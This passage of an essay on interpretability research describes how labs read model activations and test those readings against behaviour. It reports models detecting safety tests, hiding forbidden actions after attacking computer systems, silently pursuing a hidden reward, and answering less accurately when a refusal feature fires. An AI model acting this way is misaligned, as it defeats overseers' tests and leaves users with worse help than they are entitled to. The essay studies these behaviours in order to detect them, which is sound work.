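Researchers at two of the leading companies no longer aim mainly for a complete account of a model. Nanda's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. His favourite example in the talk is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's safety tests because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The model then seemed to stop detecting the tests, and the results became informative again. Nanda points out that the method was crude and that years of work towards near-complete understanding had not contributed to it.

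He wants researchers to judge their methods by objective tasks that resemble the ones they ultimately care about, because they can easily fool themselves with an appealing explanation.

Google DeepMind's team thinks its methods are good at producing insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. It has therefore given up trying to prove that a model is safe, and prefers to ask why a model did a particular thing. For example, if a model inserts a security hole into important code, the company needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused.

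Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 use a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Readings of its activations referred to deception only when it gave the answer. Before that, they suggested that the model had worked out the sum itself and was relying on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features affect one another, supported this account. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Nobody could have determined this from the answer alone, because a model that planned to deceive would also have reported 491.

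Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know the reasoning behind those actions.

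Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A hospital or regulator has no reason to rely on these tools alone if the people who build them don't.

### Do readings depend on behaviour?

Lapuschkin and colleagues trusted their map of the horse photograph because cutting out the tag changed the classifier's answer. Researchers who study language models usually confirm their interpretations similarly, by changing something inside the model and observing how it behaves.

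Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced this to a feature associated with refusing requests, which seemed to stop the model from attending to the correct answer. When they suppressed that one feature, accuracy rose to 93%. If they had misidentified the mechanism, suppressing the feature would probably not have had this effect.

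A defender of output evidence could argue that if nobody should believe a reading of a model's internals until the model's behaviour confirms it, outputs supply all the evidence and we could just study the behaviour. The objection has some merit. It explains why Nanda insists on practical tasks, and why planted faults are so valuable for judging inspectors.

Confirming an explanation is much easier than thinking of it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, or another language, to a message in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and even before the message mentioned vodka. That made them suspect mistakes in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They could have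 searched for these examples without reading any activations, but they would first have had to guess that the examples existed. They also confirmed the explanation by inspecting training records rather than by observing the model's behavior.

Some findings don't need confirmation from behaviour. Checking the 16 weights for age in Liu and Yang's small network proves how it treats age, provided the hospital really runs that network. Readings that interpret activations do need confirmation, and nearly all readings of large models are of this kind.

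A change in a model's behaviour can also be weaker evidence for a reading of its activations than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme that it normally ended with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the reading of its activations, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn the edited text back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made it end the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might show that the reading had captured the model's plan, or only that adding mouse-related activations to a model makes it say "mouse".

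A better experiment avoided this ambiguity. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading of the model's activations, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when they made a random change of the same kind. The edit contained nothing about choosing odd numbers, so the model seems to have used the belief that the reading described. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

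Readings of what a model believes are the hardest to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check that readings of a model's awareness of being tested rose and fell as situations became more or less like a test. This supports comparisons between situations but not the percentages themselves.

People most want to rely on readings of a model's internals when behaviour can't confirm them, such as when a model passes every test but might misbehave afterwards. They can do this only if the method has proved accurate elsewhere. Doctors trust a blood test for a disease that has no symptoms yet because the test was right about earlier patients who later developed symptoms. The rule of three then applies to the method, so it would need a long record of correct readings. That record would be evidence only about faults like those the method had already found, which so far have mostly been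 planted by researchers.
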